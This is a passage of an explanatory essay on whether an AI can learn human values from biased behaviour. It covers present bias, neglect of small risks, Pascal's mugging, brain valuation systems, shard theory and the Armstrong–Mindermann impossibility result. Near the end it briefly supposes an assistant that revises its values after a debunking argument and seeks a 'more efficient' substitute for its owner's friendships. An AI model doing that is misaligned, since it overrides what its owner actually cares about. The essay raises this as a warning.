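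They still favour the Monday when they locked in their weights, which will always count for twice as much as Tuesday and three times as much as Wednesday. Suppose somebody offers them one chocolate today or one and a half tomorrow. On that first Monday they take the one, because 1.5 × 1/2 is only 0.75. On a Monday a year later, the weights for neighbouring days are almost identical, around 1/365 and 1/366, so they wait for the extra half. They never reverse a plan, but they treat the two Mondays differently, and the only reason is that they locked in their weights on the first.

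So a person can remove the inconsistency and keep all the favouritism. Anyone who still objects to this person must be objecting to the heavy weight on the present itself, as Caplan does, and the money pump and other consistency arguments don't support that objection. Millner and Heal point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group of people with different discount rates can plan consistently in the same way, by giving up time invariance.

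The date on which weights are fixed can matter a great deal. If the gym member had waited until Tuesday to lock in their weights, exercising would have had a weight of 1 and the benefits a weight of 1/2. The rest of the plan would have been worth −1, so they would have gone home without exercising, and their preferences would still have been consistent. An assistant that copied its owner's weights on the day it was installed and held them fixed would have the same problem, because its plans for the rest of the owner's life would depend on whether that day was a Monday or a Tuesday.

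## Is ignoring small risks a mistake?

Unlike present bias, people's treatment of small risks has no usual direction. Some people ignore an unlikely loss, while others pay far too much to avoid it. The same person may do either, depending on how they learn about the risk.

### Ignoring the loss or overpaying to avoid it

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked people to imagine drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. They would lose points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance beforehand for one point. One urn had a single blue ball, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls, and drawing one of them meant losing 4 points. The average loss was one point for either urn, so the insurance had a fair price. People bought more insurance against the small, likely loss than against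 the large, unlikely one.

The paper considers two explanations. One is that people won't protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. The other is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels much less than 250 times as bad as losing 4. If the second is right, people take the probability into account but are insensitive to the size of the loss, much as the bird survey's respondents were to the number of birds.

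The result depends heavily on the presentation. *To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) gave the choices to 118 students in Vienna, but used money instead of points and described the risks as a number of losses per thousand instead of using urns. 60% insured against a loss of 100,000 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and only 28% insured against a loss of 400 with a chance of 1 in 4. Theil concludes that the original preference was an artefact of the experiment's design. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so it isn't certain which change mattered, but a preference that reverses this easily is unlikely to reflect something people care about deeply.

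Experiments with real money show that people differ sharply in how they treat small risks. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had subjects bid for insurance against losing $4. When the chance of the loss was higher than 1%, the average bid was close to the average loss. At 1%, some subjects bid nothing and others bid much more than the insurance was worth. The same split appeared with a loss of $40, where the average loss is 40 cents, and it lasted through 50 rounds. Fifty rounds give people only limited experience of such a risk, because a 1% loss has about a 60% chance of never happening in that time. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split with larger stakes, where many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

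Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. He calls this *probability neglect*, and it is close to the opposite of treating a small risk as zero. His evidence includes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the typical subject would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance of one. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, the typical subject would pay $1 and $18.

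People can also put too much weight on a small risk even when they don't fear pain. According to *Probabilistic Insurance*, survey respondents wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out. A discount only slightly above 1% should be enough for most plausible attitudes to money.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned about them from experience. One of their problems offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When people read these numbers, 64% took the certain loss. Others had to learn what each option did by pressing buttons and watching the results, as often as they liked, before making a choice that counted. Only 28% of them took the certain loss.

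People ignore small risks partly because small samples often miss rare events. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Most of us learn about seat belts and smoke alarms the same way, from many days when nothing happened.

The preference an AI infers will depend on its data. If it learns from questionnaires that state the odds, it will conclude that people worry a great deal about rare losses, but if it learns from what the same people do every day, it will conclude that they hardly care. If it averages McClelland's bids, it will attribute to everyone a moderate concern that describes neither the people who bid nothing nor those who overpaid.

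Some of this behaviour is clearly a mistake. A person whose sample missed the loss has a false belief, and would presumably want to know the real odds. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports insurance choices that break basic laws of probability. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance covering only terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause. But even after correcting the false belief, we don't know how much a 10% chance of losing 32 points should matter to someone, because people who read the odds make distorted judgments too.

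### A small risk every day

Suppose someone has a deliberate policy of treating every risk below 1 in 1,000 as zero. Each day they face a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost £5,000, which they could prevent by spending 10p a day. The daily risk is below their cutoff, so they don't spend the 10p.

If the days are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

over a year: 1 − 0.9999^365 ≈ 3.6%

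over forty years: 1 − 0.9999^14,600 ≈ 77%

The yearly risk is 36 times the cutoff. Under the policy, this person could accept forty years of protection for a single payment of £1,460, which comes to the same 10p a day. But they would refuse the same protection at the same price if it were sold one day at a time.

Comparing the precaution's cost with the average loss avoids this. The accident costs 50p a day on average, so a precaution costing 10p a day is worth buying. Over forty years the average loss is £7,300 and the precaution costs £1,460, so it is still worth buying.

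Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, applied similar reasoning to drivers. The chance of death or injury on a single trip may be too low to concern anyone, so people who think about one trip at a time are unlikely to wear a seat belt. They may be right to ignore the risk of each trip but wrong to ignore the combined risk of all their trips.

Whether a risk seems small enough to ignore also depends on how many people we consider together. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) discuss the rule that decision-makers may ignore sufficiently small risks. Suppose everyone in a country of ten million is exposed to a new chemical that has a one in a million chance of killing each person, and they all live in villages of a hundred. The chance of any death in a given village is about 1 in 10,000, so every village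 council ignores the risk, but the national government expects ten deaths. The councils and the government have the same information, and a cutoff does not determine which of them should decide.

If we always used the largest group and the longest period, hardly any risk would be small enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson also point out that nobody can add up all the risks to a whole population over time, including those from chemicals not yet introduced.

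### The case for a cutoff

Philosophers who defend cutoffs usually have much smaller probabilities in mind. Their best-known example is *Pascal's mugging*, which Nick Bostrom developed from informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

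You are almost sure the stranger is lying, but suppose you think there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the promise is true. Multiplying that chance by the promised thousand quadrillion happy days gives an expected thousand happy days, or nearly three years, so someone who maximises expected value will hand over the money. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days.

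One answer is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the chance that the stranger will keep the promise falls faster than the number of days rises, no promise will ever be worth paying for. That may be right about strangers, but it relies on the probabilities falling fast enough, and we have no guarantee that they always will.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door". The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it for a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1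 to the average prize, since half of $2 is $1, a quarter of $4 is $1, and so on without end. The average prize is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. If probabilities below one in a million are treated as zero, only the first 19 tosses count, and the game is worth $19.

The cutoff needs careful wording. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is $998, there are 1,000 equally likely results, and the average prize is $498.50. But anyone who ignores every result with a probability below, say, 1 in 500 will ignore all of them and see no reason to play. A better rule ignores only the very best and very worst results, up to a small total probability. This rule handles Pruss's game, but it still ignores the daily accident,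 because the accident is the worst result of each day and its probability is below the cutoff.

### Paint, bets and another money pump

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a further objection, which applies even when it is clear how to group the risks. In their example, a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground, which are identical except that one contains a chemical that might cause cancer in a child with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the cutoff, the rule treats the paints as equally good, even though the safe paint is better if such a child visits and no worse otherwise.

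A defender could let ignored risks break ties, so that the committee picks the safe paint when everything else is equal. But if the safe paint costs even a penny more, there is no tie to break, and the committee has to choose the other paint to save the penny.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who assigns zero probability to an event will not bet on it, even if a penny ticket would win them a billion pounds. By the same reasoning, they should be willing to stake their house against a penny that it won't happen.

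In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), Kosonen shows that people who ignore small probabilities also violate independence, the rule behind the Allais choices, which lets a trader exploit them. For example, suppose Leo ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and prefers a 1 in 500 chance of £1 million to a certain £100. He owns a ticket with a 1 in 4 chance of reaching a second stage, where he gets his 1 in 500 chance at the million.

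Before the first stage, Leo's overall chance of winning is 1 in 2,000, so he counts it as zero. For £1, a trader offers to replace the second stage with a certain £100. A 1 in 4 chance of £100 is worth £25 to him, so he pays. If the first stage fails, he gets nothing. If it succeeds, the trader offers to change the £100 back into a 1 in 500 chance of the million for another £1. That chance is now above his cutoff, so he pays again. Either way, Leo ends up with what his original ticket would have given him, minus £1 if the first stage fails or £2 if it succeeds.

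Leo could foresee this and refuse the first trade. But suppose he starts with a ticket that lets him choose, if the first stage succeeds, between £100 and the chance of a million. He knows he would then choose the chance of a million, which he now values at nothing. He would therefore pay someone £5 to remove that option, leaving him with a 1 in 4 chance of £100 that he could have had for free by choosing the £100 himself. He can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but then, like the sleeper who gets up at six, he has to turn down something he prefers when the time comes.

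Few people will ever meet Leo's trader, so the daily accident is probably the more serious problem in practice. Both problems arise from ignoring risks whose probability is below a fixed cutoff, because a probability can cross that cutoff as time passes or as we divide the future differently.

### A limit on value instead

The usual alternative, which decision theorists call *bounded utility*, is to keep the probabilities as they are and limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose nothing could be worth more to you than a million times what £10 is worth. Then a chance of less than one in a million can never justify paying the mugger £10, however many days are on offer.

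In this case the bound acts like a cutoff that moves with the price. For a penny, you would still consider chances down to one in a billion. The playground committee can pay the extra penny for the safe paint, as long as a child's cancer is bad enough compared with a penny. Someone with bounded utility still maximises expected utility, so independence holds and Leo's trader can't exploit them.

But bounded utility has a drawback too. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine you on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting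 any extra years, and you die shortly afterwards.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*: for any good thing you could have for certain, and any probability however tiny, there is some prize big enough that you should take the gamble.
- It is *timid*: at some point you should refuse to give up even a sliver of probability for a better prize, no matter how much better it is.
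- It violates transitivity: each swap is an improvement, but the last ticket isn't better than the first.

The remedies lead to different choices when the devil makes his offers. Someone who maximises expected years accepts all 50,000. Someone who does the same but ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 accepts the first 6,904 swaps and refuses the next, which would take the probability of survival below that cutoff. By then they have traded a certain year of life for a 99.9% chance of dying at once, so a cutoff at this level hardly protects them. Someone who values no length of life at more than fifty times one year accepts two swaps and stops, with a 99.8% chance of living another 100 years.

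Stopping there seems sensible, but it means turning down 1,000 years, or a billion, to avoid a further 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting 100. Perhaps a person could defend this by saying they would get bored. The same choice is much harder to defend when it concerns other people's lives, because boredom is no reason to save fewer people. If the value of saving lives has an upper limit, then for some number of lives, it is no better to save a billion times as many with a probability 0.1% lower.

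A limit on the total value of the world has another odd consequence, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss. Whether we should take a gamble to save people here could depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy, because their happiness brings the world closer to the limit. We can't affect that galaxy, and its population seems irrelevant to what we should do.

Philosophers disagree about which drawback to accept. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks it is better to be reckless, partly because the alternatives make our choices depend on distant events in this way. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of the objections apply only to crude versions of the moderate view, and that the others are also problems for reckless theories. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme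 risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of each view.

If Tarsney is right, how much someone cares about very long odds is partly up to them, and a system that acts for them would have to learn it. It couldn't learn this from their insurance choices, because a household that ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood hasn't shown where it would stop on the devil's list. Refusing to pay the mugger also doesn't show that someone wants to go without a seat belt.

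### Too many possibilities to check

A third explanation for the household that ignores the flood is that nobody has time to investigate everything that might go wrong, so people need some rule for what to leave out. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people who fail to insure against disasters may be maximising expected utility once we include the cost of finding out how likely the disaster is.

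Suppose insurance against a £100,000 flood costs a homeowner £40 a year. The owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average yearly loss is then 0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £100 = £19, so the policy isn't worth £40. If the owner checked the flood records and found that the risk was 1 in 1,000, the policy would be worth £60 more than it costs. But there is only a 10% chance of finding this, so checking is worth £6 for the coming year. If checking takes all Saturday, the owner may reasonably not bother, even though some owners who don't check will face the 1 in 1,000 risk.

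On this account, the owner cares about the flood in proportion to its probability and uses the cutoff only to decide what deserves attention. An assistant that could check the records in a few seconds should do so, and buy the policy if the risk turned out to be high. If it concluded from the owner's past purchases that floods don't matter to them, it would keep ignoring the risk even though it could easily check.

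This can't be the whole explanation, because McClelland's subjects didn't have to look up the 1% chance, and some still bid nothing. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that more people paid nothing when the probability was exact than when it was vague. If the trouble of finding out were the main reason for neglect, we would expect exact figures to reduce it.

Much smaller probabilities may be impossible to estimate, however hard we try. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reason to treat very low probabilities as zero when we evaluate risky projects. Our evidence may be good enough to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, but however long we think about the mugger, we won't learn whether the chance is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰, a difference that changes the value of the offer by a factor of 100,000. Rounding to zero is then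 a way of coping with poor information, not a reason to care less about the thousand quadrillion days.

Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that cutoffs are much use even as practical rules. To set an acceptable cutoff, they argue, a person would have to consider all their risks together, which a limited agent can't do. This standard seems too demanding, because a rule about what to pay attention to doesn't have to be right every time, and people can apply it to habits instead of single occasions. For example, a driver can consider forty years of trips, decide always to wear a seat belt, and then stop thinking about crashes on the way to the shops.

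## If a pattern exists to save computation, does it belong in the goals?

The driver's seat-belt habit saves effort, and scope insensitivity, present bias and small-risk neglect may have begun in the same way. If so, there is a simple argument for keeping them out of an AI's goals:

1. People have the pattern because exact calculation was too costly for them.
2. A rule that people follow because it is cheap serves some further aim.
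3. An agent with more computing power can serve that aim directly.
4. So the pattern shouldn't be among that agent's goals.

The argument works well for the seat belt. The driver wants to avoid injury, and an assistant that adopted the habit itself as a goal would want the belt fastened even in a parked car. For other patterns, each premise is open to doubt, especially the second.

### Doing well with a limited brain

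The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths built a research programme, *resource rationality*, on something like the first premise. They compare the way a person decides with the best way of deciding for someone with the same limits on time, memory and attention. The best way is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting choices − cost of the thinking

By this standard, the homeowner who wouldn't give up a Saturday to check the flood records may be deciding well.

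Scope insensitivity could come from a limited sense of number in much the same way. If a brain had only ten levels of activity to represent the numbers from one to a million, evenly spaced levels would each cover 100,000, and almost every group a person ever met would register as the lowest. It would be more useful for each level to cover the same ratio, here about a factor of four. Then 2,000 birds would register as level 6, 20,000 as level 8 and 200,000 as level 9. Someone who paid in proportion to the level would offer only one and a half times as much for the largest flock as for the smallest.

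On this account, people err by treating the level as if it were the number. An aid agency would make the same error if it sent only a third more help after a magnitude 8 earthquake than after a magnitude 6, even though the larger one releases about a thousand times as much energy. Compression probably isn't the full explanation. The answers in the bird survey were even flatter ($80 and $88), and compression can't explain why anyone would give less to two children than to one, because the level never goes down as the number rises.

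If a pattern exists to save computation, it should weaken when calculation gets easier and strengthen when calculation gets harder. Hyperbolic discounting over months and years fits this prediction fairly well, since it got stronger when experimenters made people do sums. The evidence on scope insensitivity is mixed, since seeing the options side by side removed the pattern in some experiments but not in others. Neglect of small risks fits less well, because some people ignored a risk even when they knew the exact odds.

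But a pattern that persists after the calculation has become easy is not necessarily a value. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) reports experiments in which people came to favour features of their actions that had nothing to do with the reward, and so earned less money. They did this despite clear instructions and long practice, and people with less working memory did it more. It is hard to believe that they cared about those features for their own sake.

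A pattern can also fade without having been an error. Donors gave less to identified victims after Small and colleagues had them do calculations. Calculating may have corrected a mistake, or it may have distracted them from a child they cared about. To know which, we would have to apply the revision test again and ask the donors whether they preferred what they gave after calculating.

### Whose aim does the shortcut serve?

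Even if a pattern saves computation, we still need to know what the computation was for. If we look to the environment where the pattern developed, the answer will usually be survival and reproduction. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment, which would tell us something about the human planner. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they warn that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

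Contraception is the standard example. Sexual desire spared our ancestors having to work out how to leave the most descendants. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire but defeat its biological purpose, and few people think they are making a mistake. Catholic teaching disagrees, but it judges sex partly by its purpose. An AI that served the biological purpose directly would try to give the couple as many children as possible.

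The taste for sugar has a similar origin. It led our ancestors to nourishing food without requiring them to know anything about nutrition, and it now leads many people to eat in ways that damage their health. People often do wish this craving were weaker. Yet diet cola drinkers enjoy sweetness without the calories it once signalled, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake either. Liking sweetness can be a real value that health sometimes outweighs.

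Both desires began as shortcuts that replaced a calculation, so their origin can't explain why we treat them differently. We do so because most people want to be healthy, while hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. The second premise should therefore say that the rule serves a further aim *that the person has*. The homeowner who ignores floods presumably has such an aim, since they don't want to lose £100,000. The case of scope insensitivity is less clear. If sympathy developed because it won allies in a small band, serving its original aim directly would mean helping people who can return the favour and ignoring refugees and birds. So any reason to multiply by the number helped has to come from what the donor wants now.

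### Are our values those of the planner in our heads?

In a LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser suggested a way to find a person's own aims without considering what evolution selected for. He started from a neuroscience theory that three brain systems assign values to actions and that all three contribute to choice.

The *model-based* system plans. It uses a map of what leads to what, imagines the results of each action and favours the one with the best results. The *model-free* system only remembers how well each action has turned out in the past. After each attempt, it adjusts the stored value:

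new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a rat stores a value of 10 for pressing a lever that delivers food, and its learning rate α is 0.1. The food then starts to make the rat ill, and eating it is now worth −5. After one bad meal the stored value is still 8.5, and it takes eleven bad meals to fall below zero. A rat that plans can stop after the first bad meal, because it knows that the lever brings this food and that the food made it ill.

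Real rats do both. Drummond and Niv describe two experiments in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. In the first, rats learned to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, became ill after eating it. Rats with a few days of training then pressed much less, but rats with long training kept pressing. In the second, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain. When they were no longer hungry, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less often. People do something similar when, after moving house, they drive to their old address while chatting to a friend.

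The third system is *Pavlovian*. It produces responses that evolution specified in advance, such as approaching food and backing away from pain. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour describe these responses as powerful but inflexible. In a well-known experiment, chicks kept walking towards food even though it retreated whenever they came closer and they could reach it only by walking away.

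Muehlhauser tentatively suggested that, on reflection, he might accept an improved version of the planner's preferences as his values and reject the output of the other two systems, which evolved because they needed little computation. He noted that nobody knew whether even the planner had coherent preferences.

The proposal has some attractive results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* is about the pull that a cue for a reward exerts, which is called incentive salience. It tries to explain why some people with addictions intensely want a drug even though they know it won't be worth it. Siding with the planner seems right in their case. The proposal would presumably also favour the self who sets the alarm over the self who wants to stay in bed.

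Yudkowsky replied that he was suspicious of keeping only the most coherent system because it would make extrapolated volition far easier to carry out. He said someone would surely point out afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two. Another reader observed that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the systems, so there was no reason to trust any of them alone. A third suspected that much of what people enjoy is unplanned, and that a world built to the planner's preferences might not be much fun to live in.

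Research on moral judgment gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry. *Models of morality* applies the same three systems to dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save several others. A planner looks ahead and compares the outcomes. The model-free system contributes an aversion to pushing people, learned from times when pushing someone turned out badly. If we kept only the planner, we would lose that aversion, which many people would say is part of their morality.

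A planner also needs to know how good each outcome is, not just how to reach it. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that nobody encounters value as a number. People have to assign an amount of reward to a slice of apple, perhaps depending on how hungry they are. Both the planner and the model-free system need this step and may share it. A plan to visit a friend in hospital is worth making only if the friend matters, and that value has to come from outside the planning.

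The planner also has limits that bear on the third premise. With 30 options at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering 729 million sequences, and looking twelve ahead means about 5 × 10¹⁷. Faster computers help, but Drummond and Niv note that errors in the planner's model of the world build up as it looks further ahead. Remembered results can then be a better guide than a long calculation, even for an agent with plenty of computing power.

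### Do the three systems exist?

Later research makes it harder to separate one system from the others. Much of it uses a two-step game. In a version for children, the player chooses one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and the aliens on a planet may give the player treasure. Suppose the red ship takes the player to the blue ship's usual planet, and the aliens there give treasure. A model-free learner will choose the red ship again because that choice led to treasure, while a planner will switch to the blue ship because it is more likely to return to that planet.

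Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, scanned people's brains during a task of this kind. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) describes recent findings as favouring the view that the two systems interact while people learn, and not only when they choose.

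The Pavlovian system also looks less mindless than Muehlhauser assumed. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, discuss an experiment in which a lever appeared just before rats got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new state. A stored value would still have been negative, so they must have used some knowledge of what the lever predicted. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, similarly found that once rats had eaten their fill, a signal for food quickly produced less dopamine, without further training.

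The model-free system may also do less valuing than he assumed. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people, most of whom had to learn by trial and error which of three responses went with each picture. People avoided responses that had already proved wrong when they had only a few pictures to remember, but in most of the datasets they no longer did so with six. The best explanation combined working memory, which learns from mistakes, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever response the person has just made, right or wrong. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) also concludes that habits have little in common with model-free learning. The matter isn't settled, because *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) found evidence of model-free learning in a variant of the two-step game.

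If Collins is right, Muehlhauser could discard that kind of habit without losing anything, since a process that ignores outcomes doesn't reflect how much a person values them. But this would support only part of his proposal. Collins and Cockburn argue that learning varies along many more than two dimensions and that the planner is made up of parts, some of which other processes also use. There may therefore be no self-contained planner whose preferences an AI could adopt.

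### Can we change the algorithm and keep the value?

Phil Goetz, another LessWrong writer, goes further and argues that brains don't store values separately from the methods for pursuing them. A moth may steer by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and so circle a lamp when it treats the lamp the same way. We could say that it believes the lamp is the moon, that it prefers to fly at that angle, or that it has a reflex, and nothing in its wiring makes one description correct. Goetz thinks that a human value is likewise a combination of beliefs, ways of thinking and surroundings, so extracting the beliefs and running them with better logic in a new environment produces a different value.

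Goetz tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a psychology professor who paced while he taught. His students decided to look interested whenever he moved left and bored whenever he moved right, and by the end of term he was giving whole lectures from the front left corner. He hadn't noticed until they asked him why. Did he have a bias towards the corner or a preference for attentive students? If he kept standing there the next term with a new class, had the preference become a bias? Goetz says there is no right answer.

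Telling the professor what happened seems to give us a fairly good answer. He will probably say that he likes attentive students and doesn't care about the corner, and he will start walking around again. A moth can't correct itself this way. Goetz could reply that the professor's answer is just more output from the same tangled system, and we do need a reason to give it special weight. But his general claim that changing how someone thinks always changes what they value would imply that a person who buys a calculator to do the household accounts comes to value something new. It is much more natural to say that the calculator helps them get what they already wanted.

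Goetz concludes that the only consistent way to implement human values is to make more humans, because an AI with human values would have to like fat, sugar and salt. One reader answered that the AI doesn't need to like sugar, as long as it wants *us* to be able to enjoy it. This is a good reply for an assistant that leaves its owner's brain as it is. It helps less when the AI has to decide something its owner has never faced, such as how to divide aid among ten million people. The AI must then choose how to extend the owner's concern, and Goetz is right that the owner's brain may not determine that choice.

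*Shard theory*, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, also treats values as part of how a brain makes decisions, but it says more about how they form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes a value as an influence on your decisions that becomes active in particular situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. Suppose you tell a joke and your friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with your friend. After many such occasions you have a friendship shard, which affects what you do when your friend is around or on your mind.

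If this is right, friendship comes from the kind of learning by reward that Muehlhauser was ready to discard, and Yudkowsky's worry was justified. Shard theory also explains the bird survey differently. People learn to care through rewarding encounters with individuals, perhaps a hurt bird or a crying child, and nobody has had such an encounter with 200,000 birds. The flat answers would then show how far the donors' concern had developed, and a better calculation might not serve any further aim. In the sleeper's case, one shard is active in the evening and another in bed. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* describes complex shards as negotiating with one another, which might explain why people act against their better judgment and why moral reflection can change what they value.

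People sometimes change their behaviour quickly because of an argument, a religious conversion or a set of statistics, without a long series of rewards. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) reviews the psychology and neuroscience of learning and finds that shard theory neglects such top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. This matters for scope insensitivity because a donor who reads about 200,000 birds and decides that each one counts may have acquired a general value by thinking about it. And even if shard theory correctly describes how Maria came to offer $50 for one stranger and $200 for 10,000, she can still ask whether she wants to go on caring this way.

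### Debunking values by their origin

Philosophers have a more ambitious argument from origins, called a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce it with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. According to the debunking argument, natural selection shaped our values much as the pill shaped your belief. It favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true, so our values are unjustified.

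The computation-saving argument assumes there is an aim worth serving and objects only to the shortcut, whereas a debunking argument can threaten the aim as well. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply debunking selectively. They argue that evolution undercuts selfish values but leaves impartial benevolence intact, which would give Maria a reason to raise her $200. However, selection probably also shaped the sympathy behind her $50, so they need to show that concern for everyone has a better source than concern for one person. The most sweeping version debunks all our values. Dale and Saad point out that it would leave us unable to say what an AI should aim at, because any principle we used to choose new values would be open to the same objection. They consider such global arguments less plausible than selective ones, and describe debunking arguments in general as extremely controversial.

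The pill example is about a belief, and caring about something may not be a belief. If a pill had made you fond of baobabs, finding out wouldn't show that your fondness was false, although you might want an antidote. Dale and Saad make a related point about etiquette, which nobody tries to debunk because we assume that it depends on our attitudes. An assistant that serves Maria needs to know what she cares about, and it can't learn that from a debunking argument unless she hears the argument and changes her mind.

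Dale and Saad warn, however, that AI systems could revise their own values in response to a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is sound. The computation-saving argument poses a similar danger. An assistant that accepted the argument's second premise without asking whose aim the shortcut served could conclude that its owner's friendships were a low-effort way of securing allies, and look for a more efficient one.

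## Can an AI tell a value from an error by watching what people do?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI cannot tell a person's values from their errors just by watching what they do, even if it knows exactly what they would do in every possible situation. An assistant that doubted an argument about its owner's friendships therefore couldn't settle the matter by observing its owner for longer.

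### Every reward function fits

Every payday, a savings app asks Nadia whether she wants to put away £100 today and whether she plans to put away £100 next payday. She always answers no to the first question and yes to the second. Most people would say that Nadia wants to save but keeps giving in to temptation.

This explanation pairs a reward function R, which puts a high value on savings, with a planner p, which gives too much weight to the present. A pair fits Nadia if p(R) is her actual policy, π.

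Let R be any other reward function, such as one on which Nadia cares only about the number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square. If a planner p returns Nadia's policy π whatever reward function it receives, then p(R) = π, and the pair fits everything she does. Such a planner can be defined for any policy, so every reward function fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

More data can't help, because π already includes everything Nadia would ever do. The problem is worse than the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward changes neither a person's choices nor the best policy, so the observer doesn't need to know which version is right. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a person act in enough different settings. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what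 ought to be from what is.

### Three explanations that nobody believes

The pigeon explanation seems absurdly complicated, and scientists normally deal with such explanations by preferring simpler ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann give three other explanations that are equally hard to believe and very simple. Here they are for Nadia:

| Planner | Reward for spending today's £100 | Reward for saving it | Reward for planning to save next month's | Reward for planning to spend it |
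|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what Nadia does, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If Nadia has the indifferent planner in the top row, she wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. If she has the greedy planner in the middle row, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. In the bottom row, she always chooses what she hates.

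An assistant would treat her differently depending on which row it accepted. Under the top row, it would see no reason to do anything for her. Under the middle row, it would leave both her answers alone. Under the bottom row, it would try to make her save today and plan to spend next month.

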